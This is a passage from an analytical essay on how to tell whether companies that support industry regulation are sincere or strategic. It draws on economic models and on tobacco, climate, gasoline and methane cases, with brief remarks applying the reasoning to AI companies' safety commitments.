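The 1996 terms suited this plan closely. They would extend to any company that merged with Liggett unless it had more than 30% of the market, and RJR and Liggett together had slightly less. The largest fixed payments, $135 million to the five states and $25 million to others that joined, would be due only if the two companies combined. According to a Brooke Group securities filing on Vector Group's website, the five states also promised not to try to block the food spin-off if LeBow and Icahn's candidates won control of RJR's board.

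RJR's shareholders disliked the settlement, and LeBow conceded defeat in April 1996. A year later, tobacco officials suggested he was still trying to make Liggett attractive to a merger partner. But the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer* noted that the 1997 agreement offered such a partner only limited benefits.

### What breaking ranks was worth

Brooke Group's share price roughly measures what investors thought the dissent would cost. Over the two days after the first announcement, its stock rose by nearly 20% relative to the market, or about $30 million, while other tobacco companies lost more than $7 billion in value. Around the 1997 settlement, Brooke's stock rose by another 20%, and its three publicly traded competitors lost about $12 billion. Investors evidently expected LeBow to gain by breaking with the industry. An observer can make the same comparison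 for any listed company, although a share price reflects both the costs and the rewards of dissent.

Liggett's largest reward came in November 1998, when the major manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years under the Master Settlement Agreement. Liggett's earlier deals would have let it pay less per pack and advertise more freely than its competitors, so the states would not go ahead until its parent, Brooke Group, gave up those rights. Philip Morris paid Brooke Group $300 million, formally for three cigarette brands with annual sales of about $60 million. Liggett also avoided payments of around 40 cents a pack as long as Brooke Group's market share stayed below 1.67%, an advantage worth up to $100 million a year. Brooke Group's stock roughly doubled in eight days.

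### Was LeBow sincere?

Dahiya and Yermack think LeBow's conduct was entirely predictable from his finances. He had a tiny share of the profits that the industry's united defence protected, and could sell his cooperation to the states for far more than he earned from cigarettes. They compare him to a minor defendant who testifies against his accomplices for a lighter sentence. His change of mind was also convenient. In a 1993 deposition, he had sworn that he did not believe tobacco was addictive, and answered "I don't know" when a lawyer asked whether smoking causes lung cancer.

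But there is a serious case that LeBow wanted more than to escape the state lawsuits, because he took risks that this goal gave him little reason to take. He kept going after the RJR plan had failed, and in 1997 he could not count on an industry-wide settlement, let alone on $300 million from Philip Morris. His admissions were also dangerous to Liggett. He had wanted the 1997 deal to cover lawsuits by individual smokers, according to Frontline's *1997*, but he was still trying to settle those claims in 1998, and meanwhile smokers could quote Liggett's own words in court. In July 1997 he testified for flight attendants in a lawsuit against the industry that Liggett had not settled. A memo in the files of the White House Domestic Policy Council describes this as the first such testimony by a tobacco executive.

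The strategic reading still explains more. It accounts for the timing of the first settlement, the 30% clause and the payments conditional on a merger. It can also account for the later testimony, because by then almost all of Brooke Group's stock-market value depended on its role in forcing the industry to settle. Nothing in the record rules out that LeBow also came to believe what he said.

The cost of breaking with the industry depended on a company's profits and debts, so it was low for Liggett and enormous for Philip Morris. It would have been low for Liggett whatever its owner believed, so the settlement was weak evidence that Liggett would keep its promise to stop marketing to minors.

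### Why the documents were believable anyway

The states could use Liggett's documents without determining LeBow's motives. Employees and lawyers had written them before the settlement, for the industry's use. Investigators could compare them with other companies' files and question the people involved. LeBow's statement that smoking is addictive added little to what scientists already knew, but a memo showing what a company's managers knew, and when, could help prove that they had deceived the public.

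The other manufacturers' reaction suggests that the papers were genuine. The Independent reported that Philip Morris obtained a temporary court order against their release before the 1997 settlement was announced. The companies argued that many of the documents were legally privileged, meaning confidential, a claim they would be unlikely to make about forgeries. Liggett submitted disputed papers to courts around the country so that judges could rule on them.

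An earlier leak had shown that such evidence does not need an honourable source. A paralegal had taken internal papers from another cigarette maker, Brown & Williamson. In August 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 in the first personal injury case in which those papers were admitted as evidence.

Checking documents can expose a forgery more easily than an omission. Liggett had to give the states everything that could help them, but it searched its own files and so could have left documents out, much as a lobbying coalition chooses which of its studies to show a policymaker. The states reduced this risk by also securing the right to question Liggett's employees.

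A company can accompany its dissent with test results, incident records and access for outside investigators, whose findings do not depend on why the company let them in. This evidence cannot prove that the company will keep a safety commitment it has just made.

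## Working out what the company gains from the rule it supports

Liggett profited from its deals with the states. A company that supports a rule for its whole industry may profit from the rule itself, even if the rule raises its costs, because the rule may raise competitors' costs more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Critics have accused large oil companies of "culling the herd" in this way, and have accused AI companies that back safety laws of regulatory capture, meaning shaping the rules to suit themselves.

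If a rule would enrich any company in a certain position, a company in that position would support it about as readily whether or not it was committed to safety. The support would be genuine, but it would be weak evidence that the company will keep its safety promises.

### How a costly rule can raise profits

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, models two firms that sell the same product. Each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as their total output rises. A rule of strictness *r* adds *r*/*F* to the cost of each unit, where *F* is the firm's ability to adjust. A power company with new plants has a high *F*, for example, and one with old plants has a low *F*. Each firm's profit is then:

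profit = (a + r × g)² ÷ 9, where g = 1/F(rival) − 2/F(own)

Here *a* measures the size of the market. The 2 appears because a firm loses twice as much from an increase in its own costs as it gains from an equal increase in its rival's. A stricter rule raises the firm's profit only if *g* is positive, which requires its *F* to be more than twice its rival's.

Suppose that *a* is 10, *r* is 1, and the two firms have an *F* of 4 and 1.

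| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| Better-prepared firm: added cost per unit | 0 | 0.25 |
| Better-prepared firm: output | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Better-prepared firm: profit | 11.1 | 12.25 |
| Rival: added cost per unit | 0 | 1.00 |
| Rival: output | 3.33 | 2.75 |
| Rival: profit | 11.1 | 7.6 |

The rule costs the better-prepared firm 0.25 per unit, but its rival cuts production, which raises the price by 0.42, more than the added cost. The two firms' combined profit falls from 22.2 to 19.8, so an association representing both would have good reason to oppose the rule. The better-prepared firm would have good reason to break with the association and support it.

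A firm needs more than a small lead over its rival to gain from the rule. If the better-prepared firm's *F* were 1.5 instead of 4, the rule would reduce its profit from 11.1 to 10.4, a smaller loss than its rival's. Foreign competition increases the lead a firm needs, because importers do not have to follow the rule at home. With one foreign competitor in the market, a firm would need more than three times its domestic rival's *F* to gain.

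By this reasoning, a company slightly ahead of its competitors makes a sacrifice when it supports a rule, while a company far ahead may be making an investment. If the company far ahead prepared early because it took the danger seriously, that preparation is the evidence of its commitment. An observer can examine the preparation directly, and the company's support for the rule adds little to it.

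An observer can also use the model to check a company's motives later. If the rival in the example raised its *F* from 1 to 2, the better-prepared firm's gain would disappear. A company that supported the rule only for that advantage would then lose interest in it, while one that cared about the danger would not. Kennard similarly concludes that government subsidies to help the least prepared firms adjust can sometimes lead to a weaker rule, because they remove the best-prepared firm's reason to lobby for a strict one.

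Xcel Energy changed its position as the model would predict. In 2004 Colorado's voters approved a requirement for renewable electricity despite opposition from Xcel, the state's largest electricity provider. Xcel then found that the requirement fell much more heavily on its biggest competitors, which ran older and less efficient natural gas plants. It gained market share, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement. The timing also fits an honest change of mind, since Xcel may have learned that renewable power was more practical than it had feared.

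### Kennard's test on the 2009 climate bill

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited total greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill later stalled in the Senate. The aluminium maker Alcoa was among its most vocal supporters, while its competitor Noranda lobbied against it and threatened to move to Mexico. Smelting aluminium takes a lot of electricity. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power, whereas Noranda's only smelter bought its power from a utility that relied almost entirely on coal.

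Kennard tested whether this pattern held more widely, starting from data on 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. She counted a firm as a supporter if it both disclosed lobbying and publicly endorsed the bill. To estimate how much the bill would cost a firm's competitors, she calculated the share of them in places that relied heavily on coal for electricity. As an alternative measure, she used the share in places with coal reserves.

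Firms whose competitors faced higher costs were more likely to lobby for the bill. An increase of one standard deviation in either measure, starting from the average, raised the probability of lobbying by about 70% of the base rate. For example, if 10 in 1,000 firms would otherwise have lobbied, about 17 would. The firm's own location made no significant difference.

Kennard calls these estimates "purely correlational". A firm's location is only a rough guide to its costs, and because of missing data, one analysis covers about 2,700 firms and the other 531. Still, a company that supported the bill only out of concern for the climate would have no obvious reason to care whether its competitors were in coal country. The pattern suggests that competition influenced at least some supporters, though it doesn't show which ones.

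Kennard's appendix to *The Enemy of My Enemy* estimates that at least about 35% of the firms that lobbied on the bill supported it. Investors also expected some companies to profit from it. After the House vote, manufacturers' shares fell on average relative to the market, but in many industries a minority of firms gained.

### Why a self-interested company can still be informative

A company that would profit from a rule may still be telling the truth about it. Regulators often do not know how much a stricter standard would cost, but the companies that would have to meet it usually do. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) works out when a government can learn that cost from a company that cares only about profit.

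His model has two firms and a government. The firms can use a dirty technology or a cleaner, more expensive one, and the clean technology costs one firm less than the other. Its cost is either low or high, and only the firms know which. The government wants what is best for society, counting consumers, profits and pollution, so it would like to require the clean technology if the cost is low and leave the firms alone if it is high.

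Events then unfold in this order:

1. Chance determines whether the cost is low or high, and both firms find out.
2. The more efficient firm decides whether to adopt the clean technology before any law requires it. The government sees this choice, and the firms sell their products.
3. The government revises its belief about the cost and decides whether to require the clean technology. The firms then sell their products again.

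The government regulates if it is more than a certain percentage sure that the cost is low. Suppose this threshold is 50% and the government starts out 30% sure. It will not regulate unless it learns something new.

It can't learn anything from the less efficient firm, which loses from regulation in either case and so would always say the cost is high. Whether it can learn from the more efficient firm's announcement depends on the size of that firm's cost advantage. The table below shows the more efficient firm's profit under regulation as a percentage of its profit without regulation. The top row uses the costs from one of Denicolò's examples, and the bottom row applies his formula to a firm with a quarter of that cost advantage.

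| More efficient firm's cost advantage | Profit if the cost is low | Profit if the cost is high |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 156 | 127 |
| Small | 113 | 88 |

If the firm's advantage is large, it gains from regulation whatever the true cost. It would announce that the cost is low in either case, so the government learns nothing from the announcement. If the advantage is small, the firm gains 13 when the cost is low and loses 12 when the cost is high. It would therefore ask for regulation only if the cost was low, and the government could believe it.

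Neither version of the firm cares about pollution. The version with the small advantage tells the truth because lying would reduce its profit. The government can therefore learn that a standard is affordable without learning anything about the firm's motives. The firm's honesty here gives no reason to expect honesty when lying would be profitable.

### When early adoption informs and when it doesn't

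A firm with a large advantage can still inform the government about the cost of compliance by adopting the clean technology early. In Denicolò's example, a firm with a low compliance cost loses nothing by doing this. A high-cost firm gives up 44 of its first-period profit of 100, because its competitor is still using the cheaper dirty technology, and would gain 27 from regulation in the second period. If the two periods matter equally, a high-cost firm would not give up 44 to gain 27, so only a low-cost firm adopts early. When the government sees early adoption, it regulates. This is Spence's condition again, with the cost of compliance as the hidden fact instead of a worker's productivity.

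Early adoption is a weaker signal if the firm expects to benefit from the rule for a long time. Once the second period counts for more than about 1.65 times the first, a high-cost firm also has reason to adopt early. In the more plausible of the two outcomes Denicolò finds here, the high-cost firm sometimes adopts early, and the government only sometimes responds by regulating. With the beliefs assumed above, in 100 such situations all 30 low-cost firms and about 30 of the 70 high-cost firms would adopt early. Early adoption would then raise the government's estimate of the probability that a firm is low-cost from 30% to 50%, and the government would sometimes impose a rule that did more harm than good.

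Denicolò gives the oil company Arco as a real example. In 1992 California's air regulator introduced strict new gasoline standards, which people expected to make refining much more expensive. The industry's association strongly opposed them, but Arco, its largest firm, supported them. Arco had developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and asked the regulator to consider it as the basis for the standards. A later study by the economist J. Brown found that the industry became more concentrated under the rules, so Arco may well have gained at its competitors' expense. Even so, Arco's gasoline was good evidence that a refiner could meet the standards.

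In the mid-1980s DuPont left an alliance of chlorofluorocarbon producers and began lobbying for tighter regulation of these chemicals, which damage the ozone layer. It held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power when the regulation came.

In practice, a company that goes beyond compliance, already doing what a proposed rule would require, shows regulators only that it can do so itself. Denicolò's model leaves out this difficulty by assuming that the government knows how far behind the less efficient firm is, so once it learns one firm's cost it knows both. Arco's gasoline did not show what the same standards would cost a small refinery with older equipment. Likewise, a company that already runs the safety tests in a bill has shown that the tests are possible, but a smaller competitor might find them much harder to afford.

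### Philip Morris asks for regulation

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, fought the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for much of the 1990s. It and other companies sued to stop the agency's 1996 rule on the sale and marketing of tobacco. The Supreme Court struck down the rule in 2000, and the same year Philip Morris began campaigning for Congress to give the FDA power over tobacco.

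Philip Morris denied that this was a reversal. *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, summarises a 2001 white paper from the company. In it, Philip Morris wrote that it had opposed the 1996 rule because the rule treated cigarettes as medical devices. The law requires medical devices to be safe and effective, which cigarettes could never be, so the FDA would have had to ban them. The company wanted a new law written for cigarettes, which would make policy more predictable, set standards for lower-risk products and let adults keep smoking. This account is at least coherent, since the Supreme Court had agreed with the company about the old law.

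The company's internal documents show other reasons for its support. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched documents that the industry had released under the Master Settlement Agreement. They found that supporting regulation was part of a broader effort to repair the company's image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and staff morale. The company hoped regulation would give it legitimacy, make it appear socially responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. It also planned to divide public health groups and set itself apart from other tobacco companies, according to *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), an account of the study by the researchers' university, UCSF.

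Philip Morris's own market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe. If they were right, the company stood to benefit from the label "FDA regulated" even if the agency never changed its products.

Internal papers are better evidence of motive than press releases, but they are biased too, because an executive who wants colleagues to approve a plan will stress what it does for the business, even if he also thinks it is right. Philip Morris was also fairly open about its concern for its reputation. In Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, a lawyer for the parent company, Altria, predicted that backing the legislation would strengthen Philip Morris's reputation as the "most responsible" cigarette maker as well as the leading one.

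A company can also benefit in court. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) quotes a proposal from a 1998 Philip Morris legal paper. The government would make sure that manufacturers added no extra risk to cigarettes and would keep consumers informed of the remaining risks, and adults would choose whether to accept them. Glantz and his co-authors read this as a plan to shift responsibility for smoking's dangers away from the companies.

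### The competitors' complaint

The Senate approved a version of the legislation in 2004, but negotiators from the two chambers rejected it that October, as Redhead and Feder (2004) report in *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*. Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act on 12 June 2009. It gave the FDA power to restrict tobacco advertising, to order changes to cigarettes and to decide whether new tobacco products could go on sale.

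R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next largest cigarette companies, opposed the bill, and a Reynolds spokesman called it the most anti-competitive bill in decades. The Congressional Research Service describes the two companies as having "broken ranks with Philip Morris", but which side counts as the dissenter depends on whether the industry's position is that of its largest firm or of most large firms.

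Philip Morris had about 51% of the American market and Reynolds about 28% (Higgins, 2009, *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris*). Maura Payne, a spokeswoman for Reynolds's parent company, argued that when companies cannot easily reach customers, "whatever trend is in place is likely to stay in place". Smokers already knew Marlboro, Philip Morris's main brand, so a competitor had more need to advertise. Altria's spokesman replied that all manufacturers would have to meet the same high standards and none would gain an advantage.

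Both companies had an interest in what they said, so the text of the law is a better guide. It exempted products on the market on 15 February 2007 from FDA approval. A new product needed approval unless it was substantially equivalent to an existing one or only a minor modification of it. The Congressional Research Service found it hard to imagine how a genuinely new conventional cigarette could meet the approval standard. The rule therefore protected existing brands, the biggest of which belonged to Philip Morris.

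This advantage comes from keeping new products out, whereas the one in Kennard's model comes from lower costs per cigarette. It is closer to Denicolò's second example, in which an established firm faces a possible new competitor. With his numbers, the firm earns about 27% more as a monopolist under the rule than it would by sharing the market without it, even if the cost of compliance is high. Such a firm would endorse the rule whatever it knew about the cost.

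The law also banned fruit and other flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of a roughly $70 billion market. Many people saw the exemption as a concession to secure Philip Morris's support. But it also protected Lorillard, which made the menthol brand Newport, so it was not simply a favour to one company.

### Why health groups accepted the bill

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and the national cancer, heart and lung associations supported the bill along with Philip Morris. Smoking was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, yet tobacco was exempt from basic consumer protections such as testing and ingredient disclosure. The groups had insisted that a weak law would be worse than none, because it could protect the companies from liability and invite them to challenge every regulation. They judged this law strong enough. It required large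 graphic warnings, restored the 1996 limits on marketing to young people, and let states restrict tobacco advertising and sales. According to Glantz and colleagues, the groups also believed they could not win in Congress without compromising with the industry.

The Campaign's spokesman, Vince Willmore, conceded to Higgins that the bill could strengthen Philip Morris's position, though he called predictions about market share speculative. He said that shrinking the total market for tobacco was what mattered for public health.

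Willmore and Reynolds could both have been right. In the worked example from Kennard's model, the better-prepared firm's output rises from 3.33 to 3.50 while total output falls from 6.67 to 6.25. A law can help the market leader and still reduce how much the industry sells, so the leader's gain alone does not make the law bad.

Other health experts thought the groups had conceded too much. Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians called the bill "a big gift to Philip Morris" (quoted in Landman, 2009) because it protected existing cigarettes and made it harder to introduce less harmful products. Glantz and colleagues argued that the groups had negotiated the terms when Republicans seemed likely to stay in power and could have demanded more after the 2008 election.

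In 1970 health advocates and tobacco companies agreed to remove cigarette advertisements from television and radio. Broadcasters had been required to run free anti-smoking messages to balance those advertisements, and the messages disappeared along with them. The messages had affected consumers more than the advertisements had, so the industry gained from a restriction that would look like a defeat to anyone who considered only what the companies gave up.

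### What Philip Morris's support was evidence of

Philip Morris's support for the Act was probably genuine. The company campaigned for the legislation for years. Some earlier bills would have stopped the FDA from making cigarettes "unacceptable for adult consumption", a restriction that the industry had treated as essential. The 2009 bill had no such restriction, but Philip Morris still lobbied for it. A company that was only pretending to want regulation could have used the change as an excuse to withdraw.

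The concession had limits. The Act did not allow the FDA to ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero. Before setting a product standard, the agency also had to consider whether companies could technically meet it and whether it would create a black market. Glantz and colleagues expected these conditions to give the industry grounds for years of lawsuits.

The company's support also showed that the largest cigarette maker thought it could tolerate the law. Similar information from Arco reassured the regulator, which wanted cleaner gasoline and needed to know that refiners could make it. Health groups wanted people to stop smoking, so they had less reason to be pleased that a cigarette maker expected to do well. According to UCSF, Malone argued that health groups should be cautious about any bill "palatable to the world's largest tobacco company".

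Philip Morris's support for the law was very weak evidence that it would behave responsibly, because a market leader with a bad reputation would have wanted the law whether or not it meant to keep its promises.

Much stronger evidence supported the opposite conclusion. In 2006, six years into the company's campaign for regulation, a federal judge ruled that Philip Morris and other tobacco companies had violated racketeering law. She found that the industry was still engaging in illegal practices and would probably continue. An appeals court upheld her ruling on 22 May 2009, three weeks before Congress passed the law Philip Morris had asked for.

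## Checking whether regulation was coming anyway

A company that endorses a rule certain to pass may gain a say in its details. Endorsing a rule that the government is repealing brings no such influence and can annoy the officials in charge. An observer therefore needs to know how likely the rule looked when the company endorsed it. Political scientists use the term "policy inevitability" for firms' certainty that a government will adopt a rule whatever they say.

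Suppose that 30 of an industry's 100 companies want a rule. If it looks certain to pass, perhaps 27 of those 30 endorse it, but so do 56 of the other 70, because they want officials to consult them. Only 27 of the 83 endorsers, or 33%, want the rule. If the government is repealing it instead, perhaps 9 of the 30 speak up for it, along with 7 of the 70. Then 9 of the 16 endorsers, or 56%, want it. Silence is less damning during a repeal. In this example, 25% of the companies that say nothing about the repeal want the rule, compared with 18% of those that say nothing while it is sailing through. (These numbers are invented, and they concern whether a company wants the rule, not whether it keeps its safety promises.)

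### Genuine and strategic positions

Drahos (2025), in *Breaking ranks*, sorts companies by what they want and by the pressure they are under, which gives four positions:

| | Pressure mostly against the rule | Pressure mostly for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company wants the rule | Strategic opposition | Genuine support |
| Company does not want the rule | Genuine opposition | Strategic support |

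Pressure here means the overall balance as each company judges it, so two companies can be under opposite pressures over the same rule. A company in strategic opposition would like the rule but goes along with its peers in fighting it. Vormedal and Meckling (2023), in *How foes become allies*, use a similar scheme but expect such a company to stay out of the debate. Drahos counts a silent company as sharing its association's position, so the two schemes differ little in practice.

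In Drahos's account, three things move companies between these positions: what the rule would cost a company compared with its competitors; pressure from investors, campaigners, politicians and the company's peers; and policy inevitability.

Peers matter because companies in an industry lobby together on many subjects over many years. A company that dissents may lose coalition standing, or influence among its peers, and have less say in the next dispute. It may also hold back to keep the coalition strong. It may worry, too, that any show of support for regulation will encourage the government to go further than the company would like, which Drahos calls precipitation risk.

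### Watching what happens when the government changes

Vormedal and Meckling suggest distinguishing genuine from strategic support by checking whether the company would profit from the rule and whether its position stays the same when the political climate changes. They expect strategic support to turn back into opposition once political pressure eases.

Their cases include the cap-and-trade bill that the House passed in 2009. By 2007 many chief executives had concluded that some federal limit on greenhouse gases was almost inevitable. Jim Rogers ran Duke Energy, which got nearly 70% of its power from coal. He said that when a parade forms in Washington, you can let it walk over you or "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". American Electric Power, which got 84% of its power from coal, also supported cap-and-trade, as long as the government gave away most of the permits. Some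 years later it opposed President Obama's plan to cut power-plant emissions. By contrast, the power company Exelon was more than 90% nuclear and expected the 2009 bill to bring gains equal to 36% of its operating income. It left the US Chamber of Commerce because the Chamber opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases.

Carmakers changed sides more quickly. In 2011 General Motors and others endorsed Obama's target of 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025. When President Trump moved to relax the target, GM supported him, then went back to supporting the stricter target shortly after he lost the 2020 election. Hyundai and Nissan also sided with Trump, although they made the most fuel-efficient cars of any major carmakers and had little reason to fear the target. Vormedal and Meckling attribute the two companies' position to the threat of trade sanctions, which would make it strategic opposition.

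The profit test doesn't distinguish a company that backs a costly rule out of conviction from one that is only pretending to support it. Vormedal and Meckling define a company's interests mainly by what makes it money, so both would count as strategic supporters. Checking whether a position lasts avoids this problem, as long as the company's costs haven't changed in the meantime.

### One methane rule under three presidents

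Drahos made that check using an unusually good case, the federal limits on methane from new oil and gas facilities. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes from wells, tanks and pipelines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set the limits in 2016, under Obama. The Trump administration rescinded them, and Congress restored them in 2021, under Biden. Companies therefore had to take a position on much the same rule three times, while its prospects changed completely.

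Drahos conducted 71 confidential interviews between 2022 and 2024. Thirteen were with senior people at oil and gas companies and 15 with trade association officials. The rest were with investors, campaigners, officials, congressional staff, scientists, makers of methane technology and other experts. Drahos also read thousands of pages of internal documents that a congressional inquiry had obtained from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's largest association, and from ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP and Shell.

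| President | Outlook for the rule | Trade associations | Companies publicly in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Adoption certain, but lawsuits might overturn it | Opposed | 0 |
| Trump | Repeal under way | Almost all backed repeal | 12 |
| Biden (2021) | Restoration almost certain | API and two others in favour | 16 |

Under Obama, more than thirty companies publicly opposed the EPA's limits or asked for weaker ones. The largest international oil companies either pointed to their associations' position or said nothing. A few companies privately told their associations or regulators that they favoured the limits, but none said so in public.

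Under the Clean Air Act, a rule for new facilities would require the EPA to regulate the far larger number of existing ones. One executive called the rule "the camel's nose under the tent". Another remembered chief executives reasoning that if they conceded anything, nobody knew where it would stop.

Dissenters also suffered for speaking out. An executive told Drahos that many in the industry considered them "heretics". Companies that disagreed with the industry's position on particular provisions got calls from other chief executives or were shut out of association discussions. "We weren't going to take on API," said an executive whose company had privately wanted federal regulation.

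During Trump's first term, when the limits were about to disappear, ExxonMobil came out in favour of federal methane regulation. BP, Shell and the Norwegian company Equinor followed, as did eight others, including ConocoPhillips, Total and the pipeline owner Dominion. One executive said the quarrel between these companies and the smaller producers "almost broke up API".

Other companies kept up the pressure on those that supported regulation. An executive from one supporter said the others came to treat it like a cousin they could do without, and added, "I think it did hurt us." Republicans were unhappy too. An internal Shell email described the company's public stand as causing "heartburn" with the administration. Some companies privately told officials that they opposed the repeal but kept quiet in public to avoid damaging relations.

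When Biden took office, Democrats controlled both houses of Congress and needed only a simple majority to restore the limits. The lawsuits over the EPA's authority had ended. API announced that it supported federal methane regulation in general, and four more companies did the same. API's documents and public statements show that it did so partly to get "a seat at the table" with the new administration. Opposing the rule had also become risky, even in private, because a leak could become what one association official called a "PR nightmare".

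### Why twelve companies broke ranks

The cost of controlling methane had fallen. Detection equipment was cheaper, and companies could sell the methane they captured as natural gas. An executive described the remaining cost to large companies as "real but not material".

Many companies also did more than regulations required, and an association official said large companies found federal regulation easy to support "because they were already doing it". Others operated in several states and wanted a single national rule to replace the differing state rules. Dominion made this argument to the EPA in 2019.

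Two executives made the familiar accusation to Drahos that the biggest companies were "culling the herd" by supporting regulation that would raise rivals' costs. Three interviewees from companies that had supported regulation denied it, but a company with that motive would deny it too, so their denials don't settle the question. Drahos thinks competition may have played a part but finds much more evidence that the large companies were worried about the future of natural gas.

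Gas had a reputation as a cleaner substitute for coal. But in 2018 an influential study estimated that methane emissions from the American oil and gas supply chain were about 60% higher than the EPA's figures, and campaigners were filming leaks with special cameras. A company could clean up its own wells and still suffer from the industry's bad name. BP told the EPA that voluntary action by several companies would not satisfy investors, consumers or policymakers. By this reasoning, a rule was worth having because it would force the worst polluters to improve. Drahos counts such support as genuine because these companies preferred having the rule to not having it, though for commercial reasons.

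Investors pressed the companies to support regulation publicly. In 2015, 37 investors with $100 billion in assets signed a letter on methane to oil and gas companies. A letter in December 2018 had 61 signatories with $1.9 trillion, and one in August 2019 had 140 with more than $5.5 trillion. The organisers hoped to "split the industry", because a divided industry would find it harder to oppose regulation. These totals exaggerate the pressure, because they include all the assets the investors managed, not just their oil shares, and an investor gives up very little by signing a letter. An executive whose company supported regulation said it would be a lie to claim that doing so had "moved a lot of capital".

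Investors put pressure on large producers, "going after the whales", as one executive put it, and paid little attention to small or privately owned ones. These small and private producers also faced higher costs from the rule, and most of them kept opposing it.

### How much the timing adds

Supporting the rule under Trump is better evidence that a company wanted it than supporting it under Biden. The twelve companies that did so under Trump annoyed the government and their peers and gained no influence over the rule's text. Companies that wanted to please the administration had good reason to back the repeal or say nothing. API's switch to supporting the rule in 2021 is much weaker evidence, because an association that still disliked the rule would also have switched in order to be consulted on it.

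Despite the repeal, companies could still expect to be regulated eventually. Colorado, New Mexico and other states were tightening their own rules, and satellites were making leaks harder to hide. An executive told Drahos that their company believed a poor record on methane would bring "more onerous regulations" later. A company thinking ten years ahead could therefore support a moderate federal rule in 2019 to avoid a harsher one under a later president, even if it would have preferred no rule. An observer judging how inevitable a rule looked should consider how far ahead the company plans as well as who is in office. Oil companies have to plan well beyond the next election because their wells and pipelines last for decades.

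The other explanations weaken the evidence further. A company might well have spoken up whether or not it cared about the climate if it already met the rule, could sell the gas it captured and had investors asking for a statement. Drahos warns that companies are unlikely to split in this way over climate policies that would cost them much more.

The companies also didn't commit themselves to much. Between 2014 and 2021, the public argument was mostly about whether federal methane regulation should exist. Drahos found it unclear how strict a rule the supporters would have accepted, and at least some of those who opposed full repeal were open to making the existing limits "more reasonable and workable".

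### What the interviews can and cannot establish

Confidential interviews are one of the few ways to learn about private dissent, since people may be franker when they won't be named. But outsiders can't check what the interviewees said or which companies they came from.

Drahos bases the finding that some companies privately wanted the rule under Obama on six company interviews. These took place from 2022 onwards, after API had come to support regulation. By then it was respectable to have favoured regulation all along, so interviewees may have remembered their companies' private views as greener than they were.

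A former EPA official said that what companies told the agency privately generally matched their public positions, but an executive said this was not true of every company that publicly backed regulation. The internal documents Drahos examined might help settle the question, but of the twelve companies that broke ranks under Trump, they cover only ExxonMobil, BP and Shell.

### ExxonMobil leaves two associations

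In March 2024 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, covering existing wells as well as new ones. ExxonMobil continued to say it supported federal methane regulation. It had already left one association of smaller producers in 2022, partly over climate policy. At the end of 2024 it left another, the American Exploration & Production Council (AXPC). ExxonMobil's *Assessment methodology and results* attributes this departure to a growing divergence over climate policy, including AXPC's habit of "pushing back aggressively" on Biden's methane regulations.

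The timing suggests that ExxonMobil was sincere. Trump had just won a second term after promising to undo environmental rules, so the company could not expect the exit to please the incoming government. That November, McDonnell (2024) reported in *Exxon CEO* that the company's chief executive, Darren Woods, had publicly agreed that Trump should not scrap the methane rule. ExxonMobil had by then held the same general position under Trump, under Biden and just before Trump's return. It also did little to publicise its departure from AXPC, which it disclosed in the methodology of a lobbying report. The trade press noticed eight months later, so the exit was a poor way to win quick praise.

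Argus' *Exxon blames oil group exit on climate principles* (2025) gives strong grounds for reading ExxonMobil's exit from AXPC as strategic. Three oil company leaders who worked closely with both AXPC and API said the two associations' positions had been virtually identical for years, and ExxonMobil rated API's positions "aligned" with its own. The associations also co-ordinated their lobbying and signed joint letters. If AXPC's views on methane were a reason to leave, API's should have been too, but API was far more useful to ExxonMobil. ExxonMobil had acquired its AXPC membership in 2010 when it bought XTO Energy, an independent producer whose headquarters it had since absorbed.

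Analysts told Argus that ExxonMobil could comply with methane rules more cheaply than smaller producers and might be able to buy any that couldn't comply. The company also exports liquefied natural gas to customers, particularly in Europe, who ask about methane leaks. Woods himself described the issue partly as a business one, complaining to McDonnell that each new administration threw out its predecessor's rules.

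ExxonMobil probably does want some federal methane rule. It has held this position through changes of government, and the commercial advantages that critics point to give it a reason to want one. But because of those advantages, its support is not good evidence of how it would behave if protecting the climate became expensive.

### The methane rule in late 2026

Trump's second administration has given these companies another chance to defend the rule. The EPA announced a broad reconsideration in March 2025 and later delayed some requirements by 18 months. On 27 October 2026 it proposed sweeping changes, according to the EPA's *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2026). NPR's *Trump says he's ending restrictions on climate-warming methane from oil drilling* (2026) reported that Trump told a rally that day he was "officially terminating" the regulations, but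 the proposal would weaken the rule rather than end it.

The EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) sets out the main changes. Oil producers could burn off gas that the 2024 rule required them to capture and sell. The EPA would end a programme that certified outside monitors to report very large leaks. It would also set separate standards for different types of well, and under one option would divide them by how much they produce. About 79% of American wells are "marginal", meaning they produce little. Small wells supply 6% of the country's oil and gas, according to NPR, but may account for up to half of the methane from its oil and gas fields.

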